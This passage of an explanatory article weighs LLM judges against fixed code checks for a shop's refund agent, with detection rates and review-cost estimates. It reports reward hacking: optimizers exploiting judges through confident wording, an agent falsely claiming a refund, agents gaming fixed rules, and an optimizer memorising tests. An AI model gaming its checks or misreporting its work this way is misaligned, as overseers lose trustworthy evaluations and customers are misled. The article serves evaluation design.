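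The stress test finds exploits that depend on format but misses most others. Used alone, it caught only 11–18% of answers with confident falsehoods, invented citations or flattering agreement. Tracking the correlation with human ratings caught 67–71%. An agent that falsely announces a refund would probably pass the stress test, so the shop would still need human labels.

The shop could still use the method to check its judge by removing words such as "successfully" from a sample of replies, without changing the facts, and scoring them again. A large drop in scores would suggest that the judge gives higher scores for confident wording. The published figures may not apply to the shop, because the experiments used older models trained on text tasks and didn't include agents in production.

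### Better judges or fixed rules

Wahi wants to demote the judge "from oracle to advisor" and give code the final authority. He argues that an optimizer can learn to persuade a judge but not a fixed rule. He had also tried rewriting his judge's criteria, but that didn't improve the judge.

But an optimizer can still exploit gaps in a fixed rule. Cursor used fixed code to discard invalid tool calls, and its agent learned to benefit from that rule. Shopify's syntax check accepted valid queries for the wrong customers.

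Rules can also reject good work. One of Wahi's own checks compared the passage an agent quoted from a contract with the passage a reviewer had marked. At least half of the distinct words across the two passages had to appear in both. An agent could therefore fail for quoting only the important sentence, which reviewers often do themselves.

Code can't make some decisions because they depend on meaning. For example, the optimizer might add the instruction "refuse refunds after 30 days". This is right if the number comes from the shop's policy, but if the optimizer inferred it from three failed cases that happened to be older than 30 days, it has memorised the tests. The wording is the same either way, so judging the instruction requires checking where the number came from. Wahi leaves this check to the teacher, a language model.

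Better judges reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. In Akter and colleagues' experiments, hardening judges against exploitation cut the share of answers that exploited them from 19.2% to 12.4%.

The shop should therefore use code to check whatever can be verified against a database, and let a failed check block a release. Passing those checks shouldn't be enough to approve one. A judge can assess the rest, and people can check a sample of the code's and the judge's results. They should also read some of the versions that the code rejected, because a bad rule can block good changes for months without anybody noticing.

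### The cost of review and the cost of a bad release

The automatic part of this work is cheap for a small suite. Wahi's run on 100 cases used about 45 million tokens for testing and 15,000 for diagnosing, writing and reviewing the edit. If nearly all of these were input tokens, the run would cost about $4.50 with Haiku and $180 with Opus at Anthropic's December prices.

Human review costs more. At five minutes each, 200 labels take almost 17 hours, or about $670 if a reviewer costs $40 an hour. Suppose a bad release lowers the refund agent's pass rate from 90% to 80%. With 1,000 refund conversations a week and a cost of $20 per failure, the shop loses another $2,000 a week, or $8,000 if nobody notices for four weeks.

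If the shop already has 200 labels for the old version, another 200 for the new one give it about an 80% chance of detecting a drop this large. The review saves $6,400 on average for each bad release, so it pays for itself if more than about one in ten versions that reach this stage are this bad. For comparison, six of Wahi's roughly 50 rounds, or 12%, produced an edit that lowered the score after the teacher had approved it. The shop's other gates would probably catch some bad versions earlier, so a full review of every minor edit may not be worth the money. The shop could label 50 runs for a small change and 200 for a new model.

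A company with 100 times the traffic would lose $200,000 a week from the same drop but would need no more labels to detect it, so the $670 review would be worth paying for.

These calculations leave out rare, serious failures such as a leaked address, which a sample of 200 replies would probably miss. The shop needs a code check that blocks such replies before they go out, however well the new version does on everything else.
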